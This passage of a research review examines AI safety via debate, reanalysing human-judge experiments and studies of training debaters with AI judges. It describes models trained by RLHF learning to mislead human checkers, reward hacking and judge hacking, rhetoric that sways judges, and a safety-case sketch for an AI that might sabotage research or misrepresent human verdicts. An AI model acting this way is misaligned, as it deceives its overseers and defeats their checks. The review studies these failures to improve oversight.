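It is less clear whether the debaters' replies to each other helped. The consultancy results allow a rough estimate of how accurate judges would have been if they had heard both sides without rebuttals. Judges rejected 60% of dishonest human consultants' answers and were 74% accurate overall, so they must have accepted about 88% of honest consultants' answers, assuming equal numbers of each. If judges could tell only whether each case was strong or weak, hearing both sides without rebuttals would leave their accuracy at 74%. But they can probably also tell when one case is somewhat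 stronger than the other, which would raise their accuracy.

Suppose that the strength of true and false cases, as the judge perceives it, follows two bell curves of the same width. To produce those acceptance rates, the averages of the two curves must be about 1.43 standard deviations apart. If the strengths of the two cases are independent, a judge who picks the stronger one will be right with probability

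$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.43}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx 84\%,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. This is the accuracy that judges reached in human debates. Under these assumptions, hearing both sides could account for debate's entire advantage, with nothing left for rebuttal to explain. The assumptions may be wrong, but the comparison with consultancy can't show that rebuttal helped.

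Debate is better compared with two consultants who argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. Recchia and colleagues report that this was the strongest alternative to debate in a later study that trained AI debaters.

Researchers still use hidden texts. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defends the design, arguing that it forces the judge to decide solely on the quality of the arguments, but the tests with quotations suggest that it does not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, and concludes that some of the gains come from retrieving evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that, without a hidden text, debate was not significantly better than asking a weak AI judge for its own answer.

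Hiding a text from the judge imitates one part of the oversight problem, since future AIs will have information that their overseers lack. But an overseer will often have no equivalent of a verified quotation, because much of an AI's information comes from its training and can't be traced to a page. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. A gap in reasoning ability would be a different problem, because the judges in these experiments could understand every quoted passage once they saw it, while a real overseer might see all the evidence and still not understand it.

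The random assignment of answers is also unusual. With access to the story, GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of Khan and colleagues' questions correctly. A judge who let it choose its own answer and always agreed would have been right more often than the human judges of debates. Always agreeing would not protect a judge from an AI that wanted to deceive, which is the case the design imitates. But Fabien Roger argues in *Open consultancy* (2024) that even an untrustworthy AI could be allowed to choose its answer if developers have trained it to be convincing.

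Finally, these judges had no opinion about the stories before the debate. Michael and colleagues point out that their study therefore can't show whether debate would work on judges with strong existing views.

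## Debates before judges with prior beliefs and biases

Overseers often have an opinion before a debate starts, and it may be wrong. Rhetoric or the order of the speeches may also influence the verdict. Two recent experiments recorded what people believed before and after a debate, and a third tested whether rhetorical devices could change who won.

### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The judges assessed whether claims were true or false, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles.

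GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants. Each session took about 11 minutes and had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions. The AIs could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side, but the judges couldn't read the pages. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 before and after each session. There were 448 sessions in each format.

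| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Accuracy, mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Accuracy, sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Brier score, all judges | 0.272 → 0.231 | 0.266 → 0.335 |

After the exchange, mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, while sceptics were only 5 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and made sceptics more accurate.

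The session counts show that mainstream judges did worse than sceptics only when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. In those sessions, mainstream judges ended up right 29% of the time and sceptics 47%. When the consultant argued for the right answer, mainstream judges ended up right 86% of the time and sceptics 82%. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust a confident chatbot, but the experiment didn't test this.

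Compared with consultancy, debate helped mainstream judges mainly because the second debater stopped the first from talking them out of right answers. Judges who started out right ended up wrong 13% of the time after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy. Judges who started out wrong ended up right about equally often, 43% of the time after a debate and 42% after a consultancy.

Judges who started out wrong were harder to correct when they were more confident. After a debate, 62% of those with low initial confidence (up to 40) switched to the right answer, compared with 33% of those with high confidence (70 or more). Consultants changed the minds of 42% of the high-confidence group, although the difference from debate could be due to chance.

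Judges who stayed wrong also became more confident in their false answers. Among mainstream judges, confidence rose by 20.0 points after a consultancy and by about half that, 9.9 points, after a debate.

The Brier scores help separate accuracy from confidence. On the single-answer form of the score, someone who is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24. The judges were also right 60% of the time after consultancies, but they scored 0.335, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Their accuracy had barely changed, so nearly all of the worsening in their score came from misplaced confidence.

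The same comparison is more encouraging for debate. If judges had always stated their average accuracy as their confidence, their score would have improved from 0.233 to 0.210, because they were right more often. Their actual score improved by more, from 0.272 to 0.231, so their confidence also became more appropriate. But they would still have scored better by always stating their average accuracy, because miscalibration hurt their score more than any skill at telling their right verdicts from their wrong ones helped it. They were most overconfident when they reported more than 80% confidence. The actual scores may make the judges look slightly worse than they were, because some reported less than 50% confidence in the answer they had chosen, which makes no sense as a probability when there are only two answers.

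The comparison between formats also favours debate because the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates based on how thoughtfully they had engaged and how well they had explained their reasoning. This doesn't undermine the seven-point gain within the debates, but less careful judges might have gained less.

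The study is also a weaker test of prior beliefs than it appears. Before the debates, sceptics were right on 62% of the claims and mainstream judges on 64%. The sceptics' general views evidently didn't push them towards the wrong answer on most claims, so debate seldom had to overcome those views.

### Wrong answers that fit a wrong belief

Carro and colleagues dealt with this problem by writing wrong answers that followed from a wrong belief. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built one that works reliably. They then answered a more specific question, such as what the United States did about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The right answer was that it banned such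 flights. The wrong answer was that it funded research and gave up because the idea wasn't viable, which appeals to someone who thinks such aircraft never existed.

About half of the participants held the wrong general belief. Their specific answers matched their general belief 67% of the time, so the beliefs influenced the answers, though far from completely.

The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each wrote three statements of up to 100 words, without seeing the other's statement for that round. The AIs had no hidden text to draw on, so they relied on what they had learned in training. Participants read the finished debate and weren't allowed to look anything up. In the consultancies, they could question the AI. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier debates.

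The table gives average accuracy and confidence before and after the exchange. Two of the groups later discussed the debate they had read, but these figures come from before the discussion.

| | People | Accuracy | Confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, later discussed with other people | 127 | 52.0% → 63.0% | 56 → 66 |
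| Debate, later discussed with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% → 54.3% | 63 → 71 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% → 58.6% | 59 → 68 |

Carro and colleagues base their main conclusion on the 92 people who only read a debate. Of these, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. After consultancies, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancies did not make people more accurate, but they raised people's confidence by 16 points, more than any debate did.

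The 16-point gain in accuracy probably overstates what debate can do, because this group started out below chance and so had more wrong answers to correct than right ones to lose. In this group, 35% of those who started out wrong switched, as did 11% of those who started out right. If a group that was right half the time had switched at the same rates, its accuracy would have risen 12 points, to 62%.

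The group was also small. The 95% confidence interval for its final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, so these readers may have done no better than chance even after the debate. Their final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but the interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 24 points.

Including the other two debate groups strengthens the evidence but lowers the estimated effect. These groups read the same kind of debate, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, though neither gain was statistically significant alone. Combining all 324 readers gives a gain of about 10 points from close to chance, with an interval of roughly 5 to 16 points. Carro and colleagues didn't plan this combined analysis, and they paid the groups at different rates, but it probably gives a better estimate than the 16-point gain in the smallest group.

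In the combined figures, confidence rose by about as much as accuracy. If we treat the confidence ratings as percentages, readers were about ten points overconfident both before and after the debate. So debate made readers more accurate in this experiment, but it didn't make them better calibrated.

Most people with a wrong general belief still got the specific question wrong after reading a debate. In the group that only read a debate, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people with the wrong belief and from 62% to 70% among people with the right one. Those who started at 20% had more room to improve, and neither change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

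Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% on the original question before reading the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the interval for the 58% figure runs from 49% to 67%, so there may have been no benefit.

The debate about supersonic flight suggests one way that reading arguments could help people who can't check them. The truthful debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other said that reliable supersonic aircraft didn't exist, so there was nothing to ban. Anyone who had heard of Concorde could settle this immediately. Debates may work partly by reminding people of things they already know, which would help less on questions where they know nothing relevant.

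### Which verdicts to trust

Because an overseer can choose to act only on confident verdicts, Carro and colleagues measured how accurate judges were when they were highly confident. Across the debate and deliberation experiments combined, judges were right 61% of the time after reading a debate. Those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, and those who reported at least 85 were right 75% of the time.

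Judges who reported confidence of 85 or more were right 75% of the time, compared with about 56% for the other judges, so more confident verdicts were more accurate. But the confident judges were still overconfident by at least ten points. There were only about 60 of them, and they gave just 28% of the verdicts, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 86%.

Combining several people's verdicts might also help. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. They counted only the verdicts people had given individually, before any discussion. The groups' majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident voters, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Both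 gains were about 19 points, the largest in the study.

Much of this apparent advantage comes from majority voting, which exaggerates whichever way a group's members lean. The same 216 people gained 13 points individually. If three people with independent errors each go from 47% to 60% accuracy, their majority goes from about 46% to 65%, a gain of 19 points. Final accuracy matters more to an overseer than the gain, and the groups' 62.5% was barely higher than the individual judges' 61%. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47, too small a difference to show that weighting helps.

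Discussion did even less for accuracy, but it made people about five points more confident. In one experiment, two to four people talked about the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person discussed the question with two AIs that argued for opposite answers. The participants weren't told whether they were talking to people or machines. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance, while their confidence rose from 71 to 76.

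Voting may have an advantage because it keeps people's errors separate, whereas in a discussion one person can talk another out of a right answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports related evidence from ten data sets on a scheme in which a person and an AI answer independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, partly because people often stuck to their own wrong answer when the AI's advice was right. But when the AI was wrong, people were better at rejecting its answer if they had received it as advice. The scheme was more accurate overall because the AI was usually right, so it isn't clearly better where oversight matters most.

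### Rhetoric in detective stories

Debaters trained to win might learn to exploit judges' predictable mistakes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested whether rhetoric alone could change people's verdicts, using four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants read one six-speech debate without having read the story, then decided who was guilty. They received a small bonus for a right answer.

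In most of the debates, one side used one of four rhetorical devices: anchoring the judge on an early point, fallacious reasoning, jargon or wordiness. The device sometimes supported the true accusation and sometimes the false one, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

People chose the side that spoke first 67% of the time when it used a device and 50% of the time when its opponent did. Half of this difference, or 8.6 points, is the average shift towards the side using the device (95% interval: 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone, and there was no sign that one device worked better than another. Wordiness had the largest estimate, but the wordier arguments also contained more evidence, so some of that shift may have been reasonable.

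The effect may differ between the two speakers. In the 72 judgements of debates without devices, people chose the first speaker 71% of the time, so devices didn't seem to help the first speaker. The whole shift appeared when the second speaker used them, perhaps because the first speaker already had an advantage. This pattern could be a coincidence, though, because there were so few judgements of debates without devices.

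The size of the effect depends on how the researchers selected the debates. They showed each one to six AI models and kept it only if the device moved at least one model's verdict towards the side using it and moved none the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. Rhetoric that hasn't passed such a test would probably affect people less. But an AI trained to win debates would also keep whatever worked, and it would have far more attempts. The selection therefore makes the experiment less typical of current chatbots, but the experiment is still relevant to training.

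The experiment also didn't compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge listens to a single AI. It therefore shows that an opponent's reply didn't fully protect judges from rhetoric, but not that debate is worse than consultancy, where the AI could use the same devices with nobody to answer it.

People had difficulty spotting the device. When asked afterwards, 55% of those whose debate contained one said they had noticed bias, but so did 49% of those whose debate contained none. Only 30% correctly named the side that had used the device. These people had chosen that side less often than the others had (48% against 63%). Noticing the device may have protected them, or people may have tended to say that the side they had rejected was biased.

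They were no more accurate, either, and were right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for everyone else whose debate contained a device. A truthful debater can also use jargon or a bad argument, so penalizing rhetoric makes a judge more accurate only if liars use it more.

People who cited physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. The researchers suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence. But most of the difference came from one story about a stolen diamond necklace, in which the thief's pointed heels left marks in a carpet. Anyone who cited those marks was almost bound to accuse the woman in the heels. In another story, people who cited physical evidence were right less often than those who didn't (63% versus 76%).

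### Speaking order

Judges of the detective debates were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without rhetorical devices, the figures were 75% and 32%. Both gaps are much larger than the effect of the rhetorical devices.

However, the order of speakers was fixed for each story. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap might come from the stories instead. The next table compares the debate judges who explained their verdicts with readers of a mystery website who had read the full stories. For the readers, it shows the culprit's share of the guilty votes cast for the two suspects in the debate.

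| Story | Truthful side spoke | Debate judges who were right | Full-story readers' votes for the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | First | 72% | 84% |
| The diamond necklace | First | 66% | 53% |
| The stolen trophy | Second | 51% | 86% |
| The missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 58% |

The full-story readers found the trophy mystery about as easy as the quarterback one, and the briefcase about as hard as the necklace. But debate judges did about 20 points worse on the trophy than on the quarterback, and 37 points worse on the briefcase than on the necklace, which may mean that order mattered. The debates themselves don't seem to have favoured the truthful side more when it spoke first, at least judging by the verdicts of the six AI models. On the plain debates, the models gave 5 right verdicts out of 12 when the truthful side spoke first, and 8 out of 12 when it spoke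 second.

This makes it plausible that speaking order has a real effect, but four stories are too few to establish that. The researchers would have to run each debate in both orders to separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of the story.

Studies of AI models give conflicting results on whether it is better to speak first or last. *When Order Matters* (2026) examined groups in which one strong model and two weaker ones spoke in turn. The strong model's influence on the group's final answer was 21 points greater when it spoke first than when it spoke last. Yet Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence that an AI judge can favour whoever speaks second. They avoided the problem by having debaters write simultaneously and by preparing each debate in both orders. These precautions take little effort, so bias from speaking order is a weakness of particular designs more than of debate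 in general.

### Why confidence was informative in only one study

In the detective study, 107 people rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7, and fewer than half of them were right. Accuracy didn't differ meaningfully between confident and unconfident judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the most confident judges were 75% accurate.

The gap of at least 25 points is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is more than three times its standard error for groups of about 60 and 107 people. The different rating scales don't seem to explain it either, because a similar share of judges gave the top confidence ratings in each study (28% in one and 29% in the other).

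The published figures support a simpler explanation, which is that judges learned very little from the detective debates about who was guilty, so they couldn't tell which of their verdicts were right. Across all the debates, people were right about 52% of the time, compared with about 61% in the combined groups that Carro and colleagues used for their confidence analysis.

An average of 52% could also come from a mixture of helpful and misleading debates. Most judges who explained their verdicts were right about the quarterback and wrong about the briefcase. If they felt equally sure in both cases, their confidence would have gone with mostly correct verdicts in one story and mostly wrong verdicts in the other, and the two would have cancelled out. Confidence would then reflect how convincing a case seemed, which is useful only when the truth is usually the more convincing side. This is a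 guess, because the researchers didn't report confidence separately for each story.

Rhetorical devices can't explain the low accuracy, because judges were right only 51% of the time when neither side used any. Those plain debates also weren't selected for having swayed an AI model, so that selection can't explain it either. Devices may still have distorted judges' confidence. For each extra point of confidence, the odds that a judge had chosen the side using the device were 19% higher, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048). Only 21 of the highly confident judges had read a debate without a device, too few to show whether confidence was more informative in those debates.

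The topics might matter because judges may already know something about a real technology, such as Concorde, and so have good reason to be confident. They can't remember anything useful about a fictional briefcase. But Carro and colleagues' participants were right only about half the time before the debates, so any such knowledge must have come to mind only when a debater mentioned it. Neither study asked judges what they had recognized.

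Claude Opus 4.5 could choose its own facts and respond to its opponent's latest statement, whereas in the detective debates the researchers decided in advance which facts each side would use in each speech. This made it easier to compare debates with and without a device, but it kept the truthful debater from picking the weakest point in the other side's case, an ability that the argument for debate relies on. Poor verdicts in the detective debates are therefore weaker evidence against debates in which the AIs choose their own arguments.

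Topic, debaters and speaking order all differed between the two studies, so the data can't show how much each contributed. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right 70% of the time after debates about a real and familiar subject, with debaters who could answer questions, but they were still most overconfident when they felt surest. Before relying on confident verdicts, an overseer would need to test judges on similar questions with known answers.

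## What happens when debate is used to train models

A judge who wrongly accepts an answer in an experiment gives one wrong verdict, but in training the judge's approval is also the model's reward. The model therefore learns whatever convinces the judge, and it may end up misleading people even if no one intended it.

The following example uses invented numbers. A judge accepts 80% of a model's right answers, but 95% of one particular kind of wrong answer. These wrong answers make up 1% of the model's output, and the rest is right. Testing the judge before training would hardly reveal the problem, because this blind spot costs less than one percentage point of accuracy. Suppose that each round of training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it. After $n$ rounds, the ratio of wrong answers to right ones is

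$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.80}\right)^{n}.$$

Wrong answers outnumber right ones after 27 rounds and make up 98% of answers after 50. If the judge had accepted these wrong answers 60% of the time, it would still have been wrong about most of them, but training would have made them rarer. In training, a judge's average accuracy therefore matters less than whether the judge prefers some kind of wrong answer to a right one.

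### More approval, but not more accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this kind of training affects the people who check a model's answers. They trained small language models to write short programs and to answer questions about long texts, giving an argument for each answer.

Asking people for every reward would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the text questions, one imitated the people who had judged arguments for Khan and colleagues, and another imitated visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. The researchers rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on such tests.

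Real people then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the text questions, 35 freelancers had three minutes each time and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code.

| | Text questions, rewards imitating judges of arguments | Text questions, rewards imitating chatbot users | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
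| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in how often people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

People approved of the models' answers more often after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The first row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong doesn't explain the increase. On the text questions, people also accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence. However, their bonuses discouraged them from answering "50%", so these ratings aren't reliable as probabilities.

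When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being right, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from flaws in the human judgements the models imitated, rather than from training itself.

The trained model chose its own answer and argued for it without an opponent. It was close to the convincing adviser that Fabien Roger had in mind for open consultancy, except that people couldn't question it. In debate training, a second model is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes, which should reduce the first model's reward for wrong answers that sound convincing.

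### AI judges in place of people

Training a model can take many thousands of verdicts, so researchers who train debaters use AI judges, usually weaker than the debaters. They hope that a weak model judging a strong one resembles a person judging an AI that knows more than they do.

Kenton and colleagues explored this substitution in 2024, without training the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated nine kinds of question, and four models of varying ability acted as judges. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than ordinary consultancy on every kind of question. When the debaters could read a text hidden from the judges, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was also more accurate with debate than when answering alone.

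On knowledge, maths and logic questions with no text hidden from the judge, the effect of debate depended on which model was judging. Debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B less accurate. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate, but the debaters were the same model, so they had no expertise that the judge lacked.

The results were more encouraging when the AI chose which answer to defend. If it chose wrongly, judges were much more likely to notice in an open debate than in an open consultancy, though they were slightly less accurate in debate when it chose correctly. This may be a good tradeoff for training, since accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

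Kenton and colleagues suspect that their AI judges did relatively badly in debates because developers train models to answer questions, not to judge arguments. People may not share that weakness, but they may have others. The researchers say a key uncertainty is whether people could follow a superhuman AI's arguments at all.

Carro and colleagues compared people and AI judges more directly, using debates on the same technological topics. People became more accurate after reading the debates, but most AI judges didn't.

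| AI judge | Accuracy before and after the debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The first five models already answered most questions correctly, so a debate could raise their accuracy only a little and could lower it further than that of people who started near chance. Gemma had plenty of room to improve, but its accuracy fell to about chance.

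The researchers also instructed models to hold mistaken beliefs, in order to imitate people who hold them. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. People who really held the mistaken beliefs had improved more than either model. A model may stick to a belief because it is following instructions, so this is a poor imitation of someone who has been wrong for years and then hears a good argument.

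These comparisons give little reason to use an AI judge's accuracy to estimate a person's. The same kind of debate can help one and mislead the other, and the AI judges differ greatly from one another.

### Training a model to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) brought human judgement into training indirectly. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on people's verdicts from the experiments of Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate and better calibrated.

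The debaters were two copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, that could read a text hidden from the judge. Each wrote an opening statement and one reply. At each turn, the researchers generated two alternative speeches and continued the debate from both. They then trained the model to prefer the speech that made the judge more confident in its side, whether or not that side was right.

The starting model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself, and the fully trained one won 67%. The judge was also four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters. Consultants trained in a similar way persuaded the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

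Arnesen and colleagues also separated the effect of rebuttal from the effect of hearing both sides. The next table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over several stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, assigned the right answer half the time | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged side by side | 75% |
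| A debate | 77% |

The opposing consultants couldn't see each other's arguments, so rebuttal seems to explain at most two points of the nine-point gap between one consultant and a debate. Even those two points could instead come from the consultants having trained without an opponent. In a separate test, the judge was just as accurate when debates stopped after the opening statements. This fits the earlier estimate that hearing both sides could account for the whole advantage of debate with human judges.

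An opponent may still be useful during training, even if its replies add little to any single verdict. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the text than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that change was barely statistically significant.

The researchers also tested the debaters and consultants with GPT-4o as the judge, which was not used in training. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), while for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Debaters apparently learned arguments that work on judges in general, while consultants partly learned what worked on the original judge. The debaters' result is a good sign for human judges, but GPT-4o is also a language model and may share many of the original judge's weaknesses.

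### Adding a critic

Debate also needs to work when the judge can see everything the debaters can. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether debate would produce better rewards in that case, but didn't use those rewards for training. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The comparison condition was an open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

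The study used five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. It scored the judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. In three pairings, the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points, though the gain in one of them was 7 points with simpler instructions. In the other two, the critic made no significant difference.

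Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This kind of improvement matters for training because fewer mistakes are rewarded, with little loss of reward for good work. Rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement had no measurable effect.

The researchers attribute the two failures to two unmet conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic's opinion to read. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account by the same researchers that adds maths problems, describes the condition as a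 minimum level of ability in the judge.

The second condition could be a serious problem for people. A programmer can run the example that a critic says will break the code. But someone with no medical training who hears two AIs disagree about surgery may have no way to check either argument, and so can only decide which AI to believe.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, then trained a model with such a critic. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the task better. The model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempted hard maths problems. In the debate version, it also criticized solutions, usually in at most 100 words. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. If a share $r$ of these verdicts favoured the solution, the solver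 received a reward of $r$ and the critic received $1-r$.

The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where they rewarded the model directly for being right. The table shows each version's highest accuracy on problems outside its training set.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
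| The judge, reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and perfect ones, though that gap was less than five points. The bigger difference appeared later in training. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so this stability could be worth more than the extra two points.

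Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Unlike the full-strength judge, the weakened one benefited when the solver could answer the critic in a third turn, which protected both the judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy. This is the best evidence among these experiments that replies can help. But the arguments weren't as good as the researchers had hoped, so it isn't clear that a person would benefit from reading them.

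In early runs without a word limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem. The limit prevented this, but it also leaves the critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic when the judge reached the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly, although it could learn to recognize wrong solutions well, which suggests that getting a weaker judge to accept the truth is a different skill from knowing it.

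Models trained to satisfy an AI judge can also learn to exploit its mistakes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found that when models were trained this way without a critic, the judge accepted more of their answers while the models' accuracy stayed flat or fell.

Maths problems have definite answers, which made these measurements possible. Kenton and colleagues warn that plausible arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones where correctness is a matter of judgement. They also note that their judge and solver were similar models, whereas a person and a superhuman AI might misunderstand each other in different ways. But developers may well use older models to judge newer ones. The experiment would then resemble real practice, though it still wouldn't show whether people could tell when the older model was wrong.

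### What a safety case would need to know about people

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Debate training is supposed to keep the AI's error rate low, and the company would restrict the AI's access so that a few errors couldn't cause a disaster.

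In Buhl and colleagues' plan, a model trained to imitate human judges decides each debate. The argument therefore depends on how accurate people are and how faithfully the model copies them. The table lists the main assumptions and the measurements that would test them. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates to test the first assumption but give less detail on how to test most of the others.

| Assumption | Measurement it needs |
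|---|---|
| People make few systematic errors about the claims that reach them | Trial debates with known answers, where trained debaters choose the claims |
| People's random errors cancel out over many verdicts | Several people judging the same claims, to see whether they make the same mistakes |
| The model that imitates people adds few systematic errors of its own | People and the model judging the same claims, repeated as the debaters improve |
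| Small errors in the verdicts don't change the final answer | Rerunning debates with slightly altered verdicts |
| Accuracy on questions with known answers carries over to other questions | Expert checks on a sample of research questions, at whatever cost |

Existing experiments with human judges don't quite test the first assumption. People in those experiments read a whole debate and chose between two answers, while the judge in the safety case rules on only the last small claim of a debate. Small claims might be much easier to judge, unless training leads debaters to the ones people most often get wrong. The debaters people have judged so far were also following instructions or imitating examples, and hadn't been trained over thousands of rounds to win.

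For the third assumption, Buhl and colleagues worry most that the imitating model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps to help the AI in training. They suggest testing whether the model is capable of such deception. This test wouldn't detect an honest model that reacts to arguments differently from people, as the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments did.

The difference between random and systematic errors also matters after training. Before using the AI's research papers, the company would debate each one several times and accept it only if it passed every time. If a false paper has an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, it will pass five in a row about 0.03% of the time. Repeating the debate doesn't help if the paper passes because of a mistake that people always make.

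Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure, and say nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind. They don't know how low the rate of systematic error would have to be. Their suggestions for reducing it include giving judges better tools and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for not following safety-critical industries, which use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The debate proposal partly meets this objection, because training would continue while the AI is in use. By the same reasoning, the company would also have to keep measuring its judges' reliability, which might fall as the debaters change.

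No published training run appears to have used people's own verdicts on debates as rewards. The debate-training papers that Carro and colleagues listed in October 2026 all used AI judges. Arnesen and colleagues came closest, because human verdicts shaped their AI judge, but those verdicts were about other debaters, and people never judged the debates that the trained model produced.

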